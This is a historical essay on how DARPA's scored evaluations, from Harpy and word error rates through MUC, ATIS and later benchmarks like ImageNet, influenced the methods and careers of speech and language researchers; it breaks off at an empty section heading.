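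Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) first demonstrated its system Harpy in September 1976. Harpy stored every sentence that the grammar allowed, with each word's different pronunciations, in one network of about 15,000 nodes. To recognize a sentence, it looked for the path through the network that best matched the sound. At each step it kept only the best path so far and its close rivals, a shortcut called beam search. On a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words, Harpy had a semantic error rate of 5 percent. The program's steering committee, in *Speech understanding systems* (1977), reported 91 percent sentence accuracy with five speakers, which also met the program's target.

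Accounts differ on whether Harpy passed. Reddy writes that it met all the goals and exceeded some. Pieraccini and Lubensky, who worked at IBM, write that none of the program's four systems met the requirements, because Harpy needed four minutes to process a three-second sentence. The disagreement depends on which computer is assumed. Harpy took 80 times as long as the speech on a machine that performed 0.4 million instructions per second, so it used 80 × 0.4 = 32 million instructions for each second of speech. The target allowed about 300 million, because the experts had assumed a machine that could perform 100 million per second. On that machine, Harpy would have processed the sentence in about a third of the time it took to speak. Harpy therefore met the written terms, although in 1976 it was too slow for anyone to hold a conversation with it.

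Harpy was well suited to those terms. The restricted grammar let it store every sentence in advance, but Reddy conceded that the method needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily beyond 10,000 words. CMU's other main system, Hearsay-II, was more flexible. It had separate programs for sounds, words and grammar, which posted their guesses to a shared "blackboard," and its designers wanted it to cope with sentences that didn't fit any fixed grammar. Its semantic error rate was 16 percent with Harpy's grammar and 26 percent with a more complex one, and it ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy.

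Reddy describes Hearsay-II as CMU's major research effort of the previous three years, though Harpy did better against the numerical target. If the target had steered the group strongly, it should have concentrated on Harpy. Part of the reason it didn't may be that nobody knew early on which design would pass, and Reddy's group deliberately pursued several at once. Still, with the target five years away, the laboratory was free to spend most of its effort on the system that did worse.

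CMU did not get a renewal either, although it passed. ARPA had planned to end the program before it knew the result: at the workshop in November 1975, ten months before Harpy's first demonstration, ARPA's Major Carlstrom told the contractors that the program would end in another year. The only reason he gave was that funding was "reaching a very strained point", and he asked what other agencies planned to contribute. Koch and Peterson's explanation, that Pierce had put funders off the subject, may account for why nobody else stepped in. The 1971 framework had a task, a metric and a pass mark, but ARPA had not promised anything to a team that passed.

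### Counting word errors

When DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s, it made words the main unit of scoring. To compute a word error rate, a program lines up what the speaker said with what the system wrote and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). It divides the total by the number of words the speaker said (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

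The invented example below has one of each.

| Speaker | list | the | ships | that | are | in | the | | gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | list | | ships | that | are | in | the | the | golf |

The system got six of the eight spoken words right, or 75 percent, but the extra "the" also counts as an error, so the error rate is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. With enough extra words, the error rate can exceed 100 percent.

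Under this metric, a team gains as much from recovering a lost "the" as from hearing "gulf" correctly. The people running the tests knew this. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, passes on an observation by BBN in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. Missing "the"s, BBN had noticed, made up a large share of the errors in good systems and usually left the meaning intact. The Bureau's scoring software could identify sentences whose only error was a missing "the," but teams could report them only as a supplement to the official count. Teams in 1988 therefore had to transcribe a request, whereas Harpy could pass in 1976 by understanding it.

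The score was also less accurate for bad systems. When a system gets most words wrong, the scoring program finds coincidental matches. Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, simulated a system that got 19 percent of words right. Its true error rate was about 181 percent, but the DARPA method would have reported about 154 percent. For a system that got 96 percent of words right, the two rates were nearly the same. This bias would have made weaker entrants look better than they were, so it cannot explain why any method lost.

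### The contests of 1987 and 1988

In Koch and Peterson's account, Allen Sears proposed the new evaluation system in 1985, and Charles Wayne, who had just come from the National Security Agency, organized the first contest in 1987. Reddy's group at CMU entered a symbolic, rule-based system, and BBN entered a hidden Markov model. BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. The next year five more teams took part, and the hidden Markov model won decisively.

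A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a chain of states that nobody can observe directly. Each state is roughly a piece of a sound and produces a range of noises with different probabilities. A program estimates these probabilities from recordings. Given a new recording, it finds the words most likely to have produced it, taking into account which words usually follow one another. Suppose a sound fits "chip" slightly better than "ship," with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, but "ship" is a hundred times as common after the preceding words. For each word, the program multiplies the probability of the sound by the probability of the word in that context. It chooses "ship" by about 67 to 1, without anyone having to write a rule for this case.

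Surviving documents support Koch and Peterson's account of who competed. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* records that CMU and BBN received the test material in the last week of February 1987. CMU's system, ANGEL, did depend on expert knowledge. A CMU paper in *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of DARPA's workshop that March, describes more than 150 rules for how pronunciation changes in running speech. But "symbolic" is too simple a label, because the component it describes also weighed probabilities and used a version of Harpy's beam search.

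Koch and Peterson probably have the wrong organizer. The proceedings list Commander Sears as program manager in March 1987. In *Evaluation Driven Research*, John Prange recalls planning meetings for a text program that began in the summer of 1989. He says the chair was a DARPA speech and text manager who had been at the agency for just over a year. Prange does not name this manager, but it was very likely Wayne, who was describing both programs on DARPA's behalf by 1991. If so, Wayne arrived in about 1988 and took over tests that Sears had started.

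A larger problem is that the first contest did not compare the two methods under the same conditions.

| March 1987 | BBN | CMU |
|---|---|---|
| Test speakers | 4 | 10 |
| Test sentences | 25 from each speaker | 10 from each speaker |
| Trained on the test speakers' voices | Yes | No |
| Results reported | At the March meeting | About a month later |

BBN had asked for test speakers who had already recorded all 600 of their training sentences. Each laboratory also chose its own grammar and could use its own scoring software. BBN had written the sentences for the whole task, and both laboratories had the full list, so some of the grammars fitted the test sentences in advance.

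Training a system on the speakers it would be tested on greatly reduced its errors. Douglas Paul, in *The Lincoln Continuous Speech Recognition System*, reports that a later system from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which used hidden Markov models throughout, had a word error rate of 3.4 percent when trained on the test speaker and 12.6 percent when trained on other people. The two versions also differed in some details, but the gap is far larger than the narrow win that Koch and Peterson describe. BBN's advantage in March 1987 could easily have come from the test conditions.

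A fairer comparison was also presented at the workshop. Three people visited both laboratories and read 30 sentences to each system, but BBN adapted its system to each visitor with ten practice sentences, which CMU apparently did not do. The proceedings call the March tests a "dress rehearsal." In October 1987 the Bureau supplied standard scoring software, and 100 of the test sentences were the same for both kinds of system. That round was biased against BBN, because 40 of the other sentences for speaker-trained systems were ones that BBN's system had got wrong in March.

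The June 1988 round was the first to test every team on the same 300 sentences, with a standard grammar and a standard way of counting errors. Pallett's notes for that round explain the procedures but do not rank the laboratories. The decisive victory that Koch and Peterson describe seems to rest on what participants told them, including John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entries. Their account is plausible, but the evidence does not justify treating the 1987 and 1988 contests as two clean experiments with the same result.

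By then CMU had its own hidden Markov model. Kai-Fu Lee's SPHINX, a doctoral project, did not need training on each user's voice. *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)* describes its test set of 150 sentences from 15 speakers, and CMU reported the results in April 1988. Lee had probably started a dissertation of that size before anyone saw the March 1987 scores, so CMU's loss may not be why it changed methods.

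SPHINX also influenced the test. According to *June 1988 Benchmark Tests*, DARPA's new standard grammar came from BBN, and Lee had used it with SPHINX. The test also stopped penalizing systems for confusing homophones such as "two" and "too" when they ran without a grammar, which followed a precedent in Lee's research. Because the competing research groups helped write the rules, the resemblance between the test and the winning methods does not by itself show that the test came first.

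### Statistical recognition before the tests

The statistical method was much older than the contests. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science says IBM began turning from linguistics to statistics in 1972. The IBM group's slogan for the new approach was "There's no data like more data." Pieraccini and Lubensky credit Fred Jelinek's team at IBM with developing the mathematics in the mid-1970s, and Bell Labs with making hidden Markov models mainstream at almost every speech laboratory in the early 1980s. Both men were at IBM, which might bias them toward an early date. But the program of DARPA's March 1987 workshop includes papers on hidden Markov models from both Lincoln Laboratory and BBN, written before anyone knew the test results.

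CMU had also built a system related to hidden Markov models 13 years before its ANGEL system lost to one in a contest. In April 1974, during the first ARPA program, James Baker demonstrated Dragon, which Reddy describes as the first connected-speech system to use a Markov model. Dragon got 49 percent of sentences right, compared with 31 percent for CMU's earlier Hearsay-I, but ran 5 to 10 times more slowly. CMU then moved on to Harpy, a faster system that kept Dragon's network but left out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

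The change in speech recognition therefore looks mostly like selection. DARPA's scores gave researchers a reason to take seriously the statistical methods that linguists, as Makhoul remembers it, had dismissed as "dumb engineering." The tests probably sped up the change too. Pieraccini and Lubensky report that word error rates on the 1,000-word task fell from 10 percent to a few percent within a few years, with everyone sharing data and taking regular tests. Statistical methods would probably have won without DARPA, since IBM and Bell Labs were already committed to them and computers were getting cheaper. If the tests steered speech research, they more likely did so afterwards, when any new idea had to compete with hidden Markov models that several laboratories had spent years tuning.

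### Filling in templates

At the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), DARPA tested systems that read text. Wayne explained in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) that these tests scored how well a system filled in a database template. The 1989 conference used Navy messages, and the 1991 conference used news reports.

Suppose a report says that armed men kidnapped a mayor on Tuesday and released her two days later. The template has slots for details such as the kind of incident, date, place, perpetrators and victim, and the official answer fills eight slots. A system fills six and gets four right, one partly right and one wrong. With half credit for the partial answer, it scores 4.5. Its recall is 4.5 out of the 8 official answers, or 56 percent, and its precision is 4.5 out of the 6 answers it gave, or 75 percent. The team earns no points for working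 out the grammar of the sentences or for understanding anything that the template leaves out.

SRI International, a research institute DARPA funded for this work, entered the 1991 conference with a system called TACITUS. It tried to parse each sentence in full, translate it into logic, and find the lowest-penalty set of assumptions that would explain why the sentence was true. For the 1992 conference, SRI switched to FASTUS, a finite-state system, which reads from left to right and moves among a fixed set of states without keeping track of nested clauses. FASTUS picked out names, then short groups of nouns and verbs, then patterns such as "someone kidnapped someone," and copied the pieces into the template. It skipped text that matched none of its patterns.

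Jerry Hobbs, Douglas Appelt and their colleagues at SRI explained in their papers on FASTUS why they had moved away from TACITUS. TACITUS was very slow. They had also seen the University of Massachusetts do well in 1991 with a much simpler system that did only the processing the task required. Research on approximating full grammars with finite-state machines gave them a way to build something similar. FASTUS did in minutes what had taken TACITUS hours, so its developers could also try out changes quickly. It finished among the leading systems.

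SRI's replacement of TACITUS with FASTUS is the clearest example of steering in these programs. The same people built both systems for the same funder, and they gave the demands of the task as a reason for the change. They said that FASTUS extracted information but did not understand text, so they did not regard it as a better answer to the question TACITUS had addressed. Without the templates, SRI would have had little reason to build a system that ignored most of the text. Selection also played a part, because the Massachusetts system had already done well with a simple design. Wayne did not list Massachusetts among the groups receiving DARPA money for written language in 1991, which suggests that its example reached SRI through the shared test.

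Whether this steering was harmful depends on what the government needed. Prange, who worked for the Department of Defense, helped plan TIPSTER, a program for searching text and extracting information from it. TIPSTER contractors had to enter the 1992 conference. The program's sponsors wanted to relieve analysts who had too much to read, and a filled template was close to what those analysts would use. But the sponsors had also asked for systems that analysts could adapt to new subjects themselves. Prange reported in 1996 that adapting a system still usually required its developers or someone with a lot of training. Teams could improve their template scores without making their systems any easier for analysts to adapt.

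Prange understood the danger and compared a metric to a street light under which a man looks for his watch because the light is better there, although he lost it across the road. He wanted metrics close to the core research problem, so that researchers would work on the parts that deserved attention. He also wanted tasks that several technical approaches could plausibly solve, so that approaches would compete as well as teams. TIPSTER's workshops, held every six months, worked against this variety. A team would describe a successful technique at one workshop, and by the next, several others had built it into their systems. Prange presented this as a benefit, and it was one for the sponsors, but it also shows how quickly shared tests can make systems alike.

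Prange claimed less influence for TIPSTER than most sponsors claim for their programs. He wrote that some of the advances would have happened anyway, though the program probably brought them sooner, and that in other cases it led researchers to problems they might not have taken up on their own. Only SRI's explanation of FASTUS shows the choice of task changing a method.

### Answering questions about flights

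The Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task combined speech recognition with language understanding. Volunteers asked about flights in their own words, using a simulated system in which a hidden person did part of the work. DARPA's teams then tried to answer the recorded questions using an airline database.

Free-form answers are awkward to score because a helpful reply may include more than the question asked for. The organizers therefore prepared two official answers to each question, a minimum and a maximum. For a question about morning flights from Boston to Denver, the minimum might be the flight numbers, and the maximum might add the airlines and departure times. A system was marked right if it gave everything in the minimum and nothing outside the maximum, so it could not pass by printing the whole timetable.

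In some of the early rounds, a wrong answer counted as two errors and a refusal to answer as one. A system with probability p of being right would make 2(1 − p) errors on average if it answered and 1 if it declined, so it should have answered only when p was more than one half. If a wrong answer had also counted as one error, the same system should always have answered, even when it was likely to be wrong.

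The choice of data probably mattered more. The 1,000-word task had used sentences that people read aloud from a list. ATIS used spontaneous speech, full of false starts, repetitions and "um"s, and Pieraccini and Lubensky write that conventional parsing failed on it. A method from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, which looked for meaningful phrases without requiring a complete parse, did better, and other institutions soon adopted versions of it. Pieraccini had worked on that method at Bell Laboratories, so he is partly judging his own work. But the account fits what happened with FASTUS, where researchers also gave up complete grammatical analysis when they had to get answers out of messy language. According to Wayne, AT&T took part voluntarily, so DARPA again influenced the field through a group it was not paying.

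ATIS also favored conversations in which only the user asks questions, because it tested systems on recordings. A recorded question has a fixed right answer only if the system does nothing to change what the user says next, and a recording can't reply to a system that asks "Morning or evening?" Pieraccini and Lubensky note that in ATIS the user mostly asked and the machine only answered, which left unsolved the ordinary case in which both ask questions. DARPA started another program, Communicator, to work on that case.

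Two startups, SpeechWorks and Nuance, meanwhile sold systems that were nearly the opposite of ATIS: they asked all the questions and accepted only narrow replies, such as a package number. UPS, FedEx and several airlines bought them. Callers cared mainly about finishing quickly and hardly at all about speaking freely. The startups had grown out of MIT and SRI, both of which DARPA had funded to work on spoken language, so the research was useful to them. But neither word error rates nor the scoring of ATIS answers measured how quickly callers could finish.

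### What language researchers remember

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. A team led by Sireesh Gururaja conducted the interviews between November 2022 and May 2023. About 69 percent of the interviewees worked in universities and the rest in industry. The team found some of them through referrals, and coded the transcripts for recurring themes. It also counted citations and terms in NLP papers, mainly to check that the changes interviewees described had taken place.

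Many interviewees placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as statistical models replaced rules and the field grew too large for everyone to know everyone else. They offered two explanations, neither of which depends on funders. Some thought that researchers from machine learning and statistics had brought the practice with them. Others saw benchmarks as a way to keep track of progress once researchers could no longer do so through personal acquaintance.

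One interviewee blamed DARPA, particularly Anthony Tether, who became its director in 2001. Before Tether, this person said, DARPA paid for "crazy" ideas that might produce a breakthrough. Afterwards the attitude was, "We're going to run these metrics every year." Other interviewees named Wayne and Sears as the important figures.

Most of the study's material on DARPA comes from one interviewee, identified as number 21. This person used the phrase "patient money," gave the account of Tether, and complained that a typical paper now has to gain "another 2%" on a benchmark. The account of Tether also does not quite fit the dates, because he did not introduce regular testing. DARPA's speech contractors were already taking tests twice in 1987, and TIPSTER evaluated its contractors three times in its first two years. Tether may well have extended regular testing to researchers who had not faced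 it before, and they would have experienced this as a new policy.

Interviewees disagreed sharply about the effects. Some regretted that DARPA had stopped paying for ideas that did not score well immediately, and gave neural networks, which remained out of favor until about 2011, as the main example. Others said comparing results had brought people together and rescued the field from methods that were elegant but worked badly. Both groups could be right about different methods, because yearly tests help weed out methods that will never work but can also weed out ones that would have worked fifteen years later.

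Makhoul gave Koch and Peterson a different reason for the neglect of neural networks. He said the networks were slow and difficult to train on the computers of the time, and researchers lost interest as other methods became popular. If that is the main reason, longer-term funding would have kept a few more people working on neural networks in the 1990s, but the results that came once graphics processors made training fast might not have arrived much sooner.

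### Complaints from inside the field

In 1996 Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan published a paper with the half-joking title *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates*. They argued that researchers had tuned the leading speech systems for so long that almost any really new idea would make them worse at first. A field that accepts only reductions in error will therefore reject the ideas it needs for larger gains later. The three researchers proposed several lines of research that might raise error rates for a while, including different ways of extracting information from sound and of training models to tell rival words apart.

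Bourlard and Morgan were describing the problem of hill-climbing from their own experience. They had been combining neural networks with hidden Markov models, so they had a personal stake in more tolerance for unfashionable methods. The later success of neural networks in speech recognition makes their complaint more persuasive now than it might have been in 1996. But tolerance might still have been expensive, because a funder at the time would also have had to support many ideas that raised error rates and never went on to lower them.

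Church's criticism carries some weight because he helped bring about the change he complains of. He and others started a series of workshops in 1993 to make a little room for research based on large collections of text. In 2011 he wrote that they had perhaps been too successful and that "now there is no longer much room for anything else." Evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s and standard ten years later. Church and Hestness warn that evaluation can turn into "mindless metrics," with publication depending on numbers and hardly at all on insight. They do not want to go back, however, because they regard the alternative as debates with no content, which the highest-paid person in the room wins.

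Mark Liberman, who had run linguistics research at Bell Labs, is the best-known defender of DARPA's tests. He acknowledges that not everyone enjoyed them, and one colleague complained to him that formal evaluation was "like being in first grade again." In his 2015 Centre Cournot talk, *Why HLT Works*, he described the period of Pierce's attacks as a "crisis of credibility" and credited independent scoring on shared data with ending it. Wayne's 1991 summary adds a second defense, which is that scored tasks were only part of what DARPA funded. Both of his programs combined "objective performance evaluation" with basic research, which in speech was meant to supply the next generation of advances.

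Liberman's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks DARPA should have kept funding speech research without tests, but it doesn't address the objection from Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan, who accepted testing but opposed the rule that every step had to lower the error rate. Wayne's basic research was the most obvious place for ideas that would fail that rule. We would learn more about DARPA's influence on methods from how much money that research received, and whether researchers could stay on it for long without good scores, than from either side's general argument.

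### How far to trust the participants

Participants are unreliable about dates. Wayne and Tether were both memorable, and people have credited each of them with tests that DARPA was running before he arrived. The order matters because a policy can't have changed people's methods before it existed. The test notes of 1987 and 1988 are a better source for dates than the interviews, because Pallett wrote them at the time for people who had taken part and could have corrected him.

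Testimony is better evidence than the records of why researchers made their choices, especially when it goes against the speaker's interest. SRI's researchers had spent years on TACITUS and gained nothing by admitting that a simpler system had impressed them. Reddy had reason to praise Harpy but still pointed out that it would not extend easily to larger vocabularies. But even candid witnesses can explain only the choices they made. Hobbs and Appelt could say why they built FASTUS, but not what TACITUS would have become after five more years under a metric that rewarded understanding.

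Researchers who left the field might know the most about abandoned methods, but they are the hardest to find. Gururaja's team interviewed researchers, most of whom had stayed and done well under the field's rules. One described colleagues from linguistics departments who had left NLP because its focus on machine learning alienated them.

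## What publication and career data show

Researchers can use publication records to check what participants in DARPA's tests remember, because every paper carries a date and its authors' names. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) keeps an online archive of papers from its journal, conferences and related workshops. *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) used this archive to follow researchers from one subject to another, and concluded that the government's tests and workshops of 1989 to 1994 had transformed the field.

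### Four periods of language research

The archive held about 13,000 papers by about 11,000 authors, published between 1965 and 2008. Anderson and colleagues dropped the papers from before 1980, which were sparse. They then ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same papers. One group, for example, included "template," "slot," "message" and "MUC." Two senior researchers labeled the 100 groups the model produced and threw out 27 that had no real subject, such as a group of pronouns, which left 73 topics. A paper counted toward a topic if the model attributed at least a tenth of it to that topic.

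For each year, Anderson and colleagues counted how many people had written on both topics in each pair. They then calculated the correlation between every two years' counts and grouped the years that were most alike. In 1990, for example, 40 people might have written about both speech recognition and ATIS, DARPA's flight-information task, and five about both speech recognition and grammar. If the 1991 counts were similar across all the pairs, the two years would be grouped together. If nobody had written about both speech recognition and ATIS in 1985, that year would go in a different group.

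They also measured author retention by dividing the number of people who published in both of two adjacent three-year windows by the number who published in either. The main results cover authors with at least ten papers, but the trend was similar without that minimum.

| Period | Typical subjects | Retention of authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1988 | Language understanding, parsing, formal grammars | Low |
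| 1989–1994 | MUC, ATIS, speech recognition | Jumps |
| 1995–2001 | No stable pattern from year to year | Falls, but stays above the 1980s |
| 2002–2008 | Statistical translation, information extraction, sentiment | Climbs to its highest level |

Anderson and colleagues looked at authors whose first paper in the archive dates from 1989. Of the 50 most prolific, all with more than eight papers, 25 were speech recognition researchers. After the government evaluations ended, 16 of those 25 never published at ACL conferences again. The other nine kept publishing there, mainly by moving from speech toward written language.

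The study's conclusion states that the evaluations and workshops "caused an influx of speech scientists, a large percentage of whom remained." The claims in the body of the paper are more tentative. Outside funding "presumably" caused the jump in retention, and the speech researchers who stayed "may partly" explain why it did not fall all the way back.

Nine of the 25 authors stayed, or 36 percent, which is low for "a large percentage." That figure probably also overstates how many speech researchers stayed, because the sample includes only prolific authors, and staying in a field is one way to become prolific. Anderson and colleagues do not say how many of the other 25 authors left, so the 16 departures cannot be compared with a baseline. Those 16 may have continued doing speech research, which has its own conferences outside the ACL.

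### Other explanations for the jump in 1989

*Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, a similar study that Jurafsky published with Hall and Manning four years earlier, complicates this one. It ran a topic model on about 12,500 papers from the same archive and found a huge spike in speech recognition from 1989 to 1994. Those are exactly the years in which DARPA held its joint Speech and Natural Language Workshop, whose papers are in the archive. DARPA strongly encouraged its grantees to attend the workshop, and nobody could attend MUC without taking the test.

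Speech researchers appear to arrive in 1989 partly because the archive began to cover a meeting they attended. Some had been presenting papers to DARPA since at least March 1987.

Adding a workshop can also raise retention without changing anyone's behavior. Suppose the ordinary conferences have 100 authors in each of two windows, and 30 appear in both. The overlap is 30 out of 170 distinct authors, or 18 percent. Now add a workshop series with 50 grantees who attend every year and publish nowhere else in the archive. The overlap becomes 80 out of 220, or 36 percent. The same problem could affect the periods, because Anderson and colleagues give larger topics more weight. They do not report repeating the analysis without the DARPA workshops and MUC, which would show how much of the jump remains.

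The main explanations predict different shapes for the retention curve:

| Explanation | 1989–1994 | After 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers got cheaper | Gradual rise | Further rise |
| New collections of text became available | Rise | No fall, since the collections remain |
| The archive added DARPA's workshops, which then ended | Sudden jump | Return to the old level |
| DARPA's money and meetings drew people in | Sudden jump | Fall, with some people staying |

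The real curve jumps and then falls partway back. Cheaper computers and new text cannot explain the fall, although they could explain why retention settled above its old level. DARPA's influence could explain the whole curve, but so could added workshop papers combined with cheaper computers. The nine speech researchers who changed subject are better evidence than the curve, because their later papers appeared after the workshops had stopped.

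I accept that DARPA's money and meetings brought some speech researchers into contact with language research and that a minority stayed. The data cannot show that the scoring caused this, because an unscored workshop with the same funding and guests might have had the same effect.

 

Evidence about methods, rather than people, points to an earlier start. Hall and colleagues found that probabilistic models began to rise around 1988, before the joint workshops. None of the ten papers they listed as most representative of probabilistic models and classifiers that year came from a DARPA workshop. Six either dealt with speech or had authors who had published on it. Those authors included the groups at IBM and AT&T, which had taken up statistics before DARPA's first contest. Hall and colleagues also found that research on meaning and understanding was declining from 1978, the first year they studied,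 well before DARPA scored anyone on filling in templates.

Anderson and colleagues call the evaluations a "bridge" to modern probabilistic methods, because authors moved from MUC into a cluster of topics with that name. At that early stage, however, the cluster consisted mostly of evaluation metrics and experimental procedure, so at first these authors brought a way of testing systems from MUC. They also brought the task of named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organizations in text. MUC authors were prominent in early work on this task, and it remained a standard problem after MUC ended. The career data therefore provide stronger evidence of a lasting influence on what language researchers worked on and how they tested it than of an influence on which methods they chose.

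### The monoculture thesis

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a monoculture, devoted to building ever-larger deep learning models at the expense of other approaches. They interviewed 45 people and searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords associated with five approaches. They then used a statistical method called LiteRate to estimate how quickly papers on each approach were appearing and when that rate changed.

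Deep learning papers surged in 2013, while publication rates for other approaches stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson write that the rivals "effectively faded away," and explain in a footnote that in an exponentially growing field, a constant number of papers amounts to a decline. If a method accounts for 200 papers a year while the field grows from 4,000 papers to 10,000, its share falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. But as many people may be working on it as before, and the newcomers to the field may have chosen deep learning. Showing that deep learning drew researchers away from other methods would require following individual authors, as Anderson and colleagues did.

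The timing is a bigger problem for the thesis. If benchmarks alone produced monocultures, one should have appeared sooner. DARPA's scored contests began in the late 1980s, but the field did not narrow until about 25 years later. In between, researchers favored several approaches in turn. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, whose reasoning people can inspect, were popular in the early 1990s. Support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two categories by the widest margin, took over in the mid-1990s. More flexible Bayesian models joined them in the 2000s.

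Koch and Peterson argue that with the small datasets and slow computers of the time, the approaches were about equally accurate, so a score could not eliminate any of them. Reviewers and theorists also cared about qualities other than accuracy. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose one method reaches 85 percent accuracy with 1,000 examples and 88 percent with 100,000, while another reaches 60 and then 95. A learning curve shows that the first method is better when data are scarce, but a benchmark table based on 100,000 examples shows only that the second is more accurate. Such tables have since largely replaced learning curves.

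After 2012, neural networks gained an advantage over other methods. Researchers could make them more accurate by enlarging them and giving them more data, while other methods gained much less from the new hardware. Once publication depended on the best score, the safest choice for researchers across the field was to improve the leading network slightly. Benchmark scores did not fall when a network used more electricity or was impossible to explain.

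By then, however, government funders were no longer the main force. Church told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters." Koch and Peterson put US government spending on AI research in 2022 at more than $6 billion, compared with at least $20 billion at Google, Microsoft and Meta. If benchmarks narrowed the field, it was mostly companies and conferences that enforced their use, following a practice DARPA had helped to establish. DARPA's influence was therefore much less direct than that of a funder steering its own grantees. The publication counts also cannot separate the effect of benchmarks from that of graphics processors, since either would produce a surge in 2013.

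Koch and Peterson's revised version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, moves in this direction. Their 2024 abstract treated an intervention by the US government as the turning point. The revised abstract does not mention the government and describes an "intricate symbiosis" in which benchmarking and deep learning strengthened each other. This fits the 25-year gap better but gives DARPA a smaller role. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, also presents a moderate form of the thesis, in which benchmarks are only partly responsible for the disappearance of rival methods. The University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a summary of Koch's research, still calls the move from peer review to benchmarking "pivotal."

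### How neural networks survived

Neural networks were out of favor for much of the 1990s and 2000s, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), one of their main supporters in those years, did not ask for scores. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularize the standard way of training networks with several layers, moved to the University of Toronto in 1987. According to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), he became a CIFAR fellow that year and also received money from Canada's science and engineering research council.

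In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Its stated objectives were to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. These objectives included no dataset, metric or pass mark. The members included neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists as well as computer scientists. In 2005 the program opened a summer school with 28 students. In *Our Story*, CIFAR says it provides "time and intellectual freedom."

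These accounts come from CIFAR itself, which raises money from donors, and they describe a success. A fair test of funding without metrics would also count programs that gave researchers the same freedom and produced little, but few people write histories of those programs.

DARPA also funded neural networks despite its preference for scores, although CIFAR's support seems to have been steadier. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that DARPA was about to announce two years of seed grants for them, after a study it had commissioned from Lincoln Laboratory recommended more funding over eight years. In 2010, DARPA started a program called Deep Learning, two years before the result that made the method famous.

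### The ImageNet contest of 2012

The famous result came on a benchmark that a professor, not a funder, decided to build. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, against colleagues' advice and at some risk to her laboratory's finances. The full collection had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. When it attracted little notice, Li turned a smaller version, with 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, into an annual contest.

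Support vector machines won the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first. In 2012 Hinton's group entered AlexNet. The correct label was among its five best guesses for 85 percent of images (its top-5 accuracy), ten percentage points above the previous year's winner.

AlexNet's design was similar to one that Yann LeCun, a member of the CIFAR program, had described in 1998. LeCun's network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights. Hinton's students trained AlexNet on two graphics processors, hundreds of times faster than they could have on an ordinary processor.

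AlexNet's victory was therefore a case of selection, and it is evidence against the idea that benchmarks always protect the leading method. Small improvements to support vector machines won the contest in its first two years, but a method that most of the field had given up on won in the third. Hinton's group could enter a finished network only because someone had funded the work while it was unfashionable. A funder that wanted the same outcome would have needed both the long-term program and the open contest.

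The size of the dataset mattered too. Li's earlier benchmark, Caltech 101, had only 9,000 images, far too few for a network with 60 million weights. Li's choice of a much larger collection for ImageNet favored methods that need a lot of data, although she was hardly thinking about neural networks at the time. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls ImageNet "inseparable" from the deep learning revolution. That is fair, but the same networks might also have won elsewhere. Koch and Peterson note that these networks were making similar gains on other image datasets and in language.

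### What the military asked for

Calls for proposals show what funders wanted before anyone did the research. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) started with 46,175 calls from a US government database, kept those from the Department of Defense, and ended up with 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They used search tools and a topic model to choose documents for close reading, and say they did not intend a quantitative analysis. Gururaja also led the interviews with language researchers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

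In three recurring basic research programs, calls for proposals became more specific about methods. A 2011 call on game theory was broad, covering ways to handle imperfect information. A 2017 call named deep learning, and a 2024 call was entirely about generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake examples and another is trained to detect them. AI also began to appear in calls on other subjects. In 2016, the neuroscience section of a fellowship program invited research to help with soldiers' sleep deprivation and brain injuries. Later versions focused mostly on how findings about the brain could inform AI.

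Academic research often influenced the military's funding calls, rather than the other way around. Widder and colleagues found that techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became prominent among academics. The 2024 call mentioned generative adversarial networks, for example, which researchers had introduced in 2014. The military was funding techniques that were already popular, which could reinforce a trend but not start it.

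Some funding calls opposed the prevailing methods. In 2010 DARPA's Mind's Eye program criticized computer vision for relying on statistics and benchmark datasets, and asked for cameras that could also reason with symbols. In calls from 2017 and 2018, funders criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, and several calls prohibited its use. Deep learning kept growing throughout those years, so these funders did not redirect the field as a whole, though they may have changed what their own grantees built. Widder and colleagues studied the calls, not the grants that followed. A call that names a method also differs from one that sets a metric.

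### What counts of papers and people can establish

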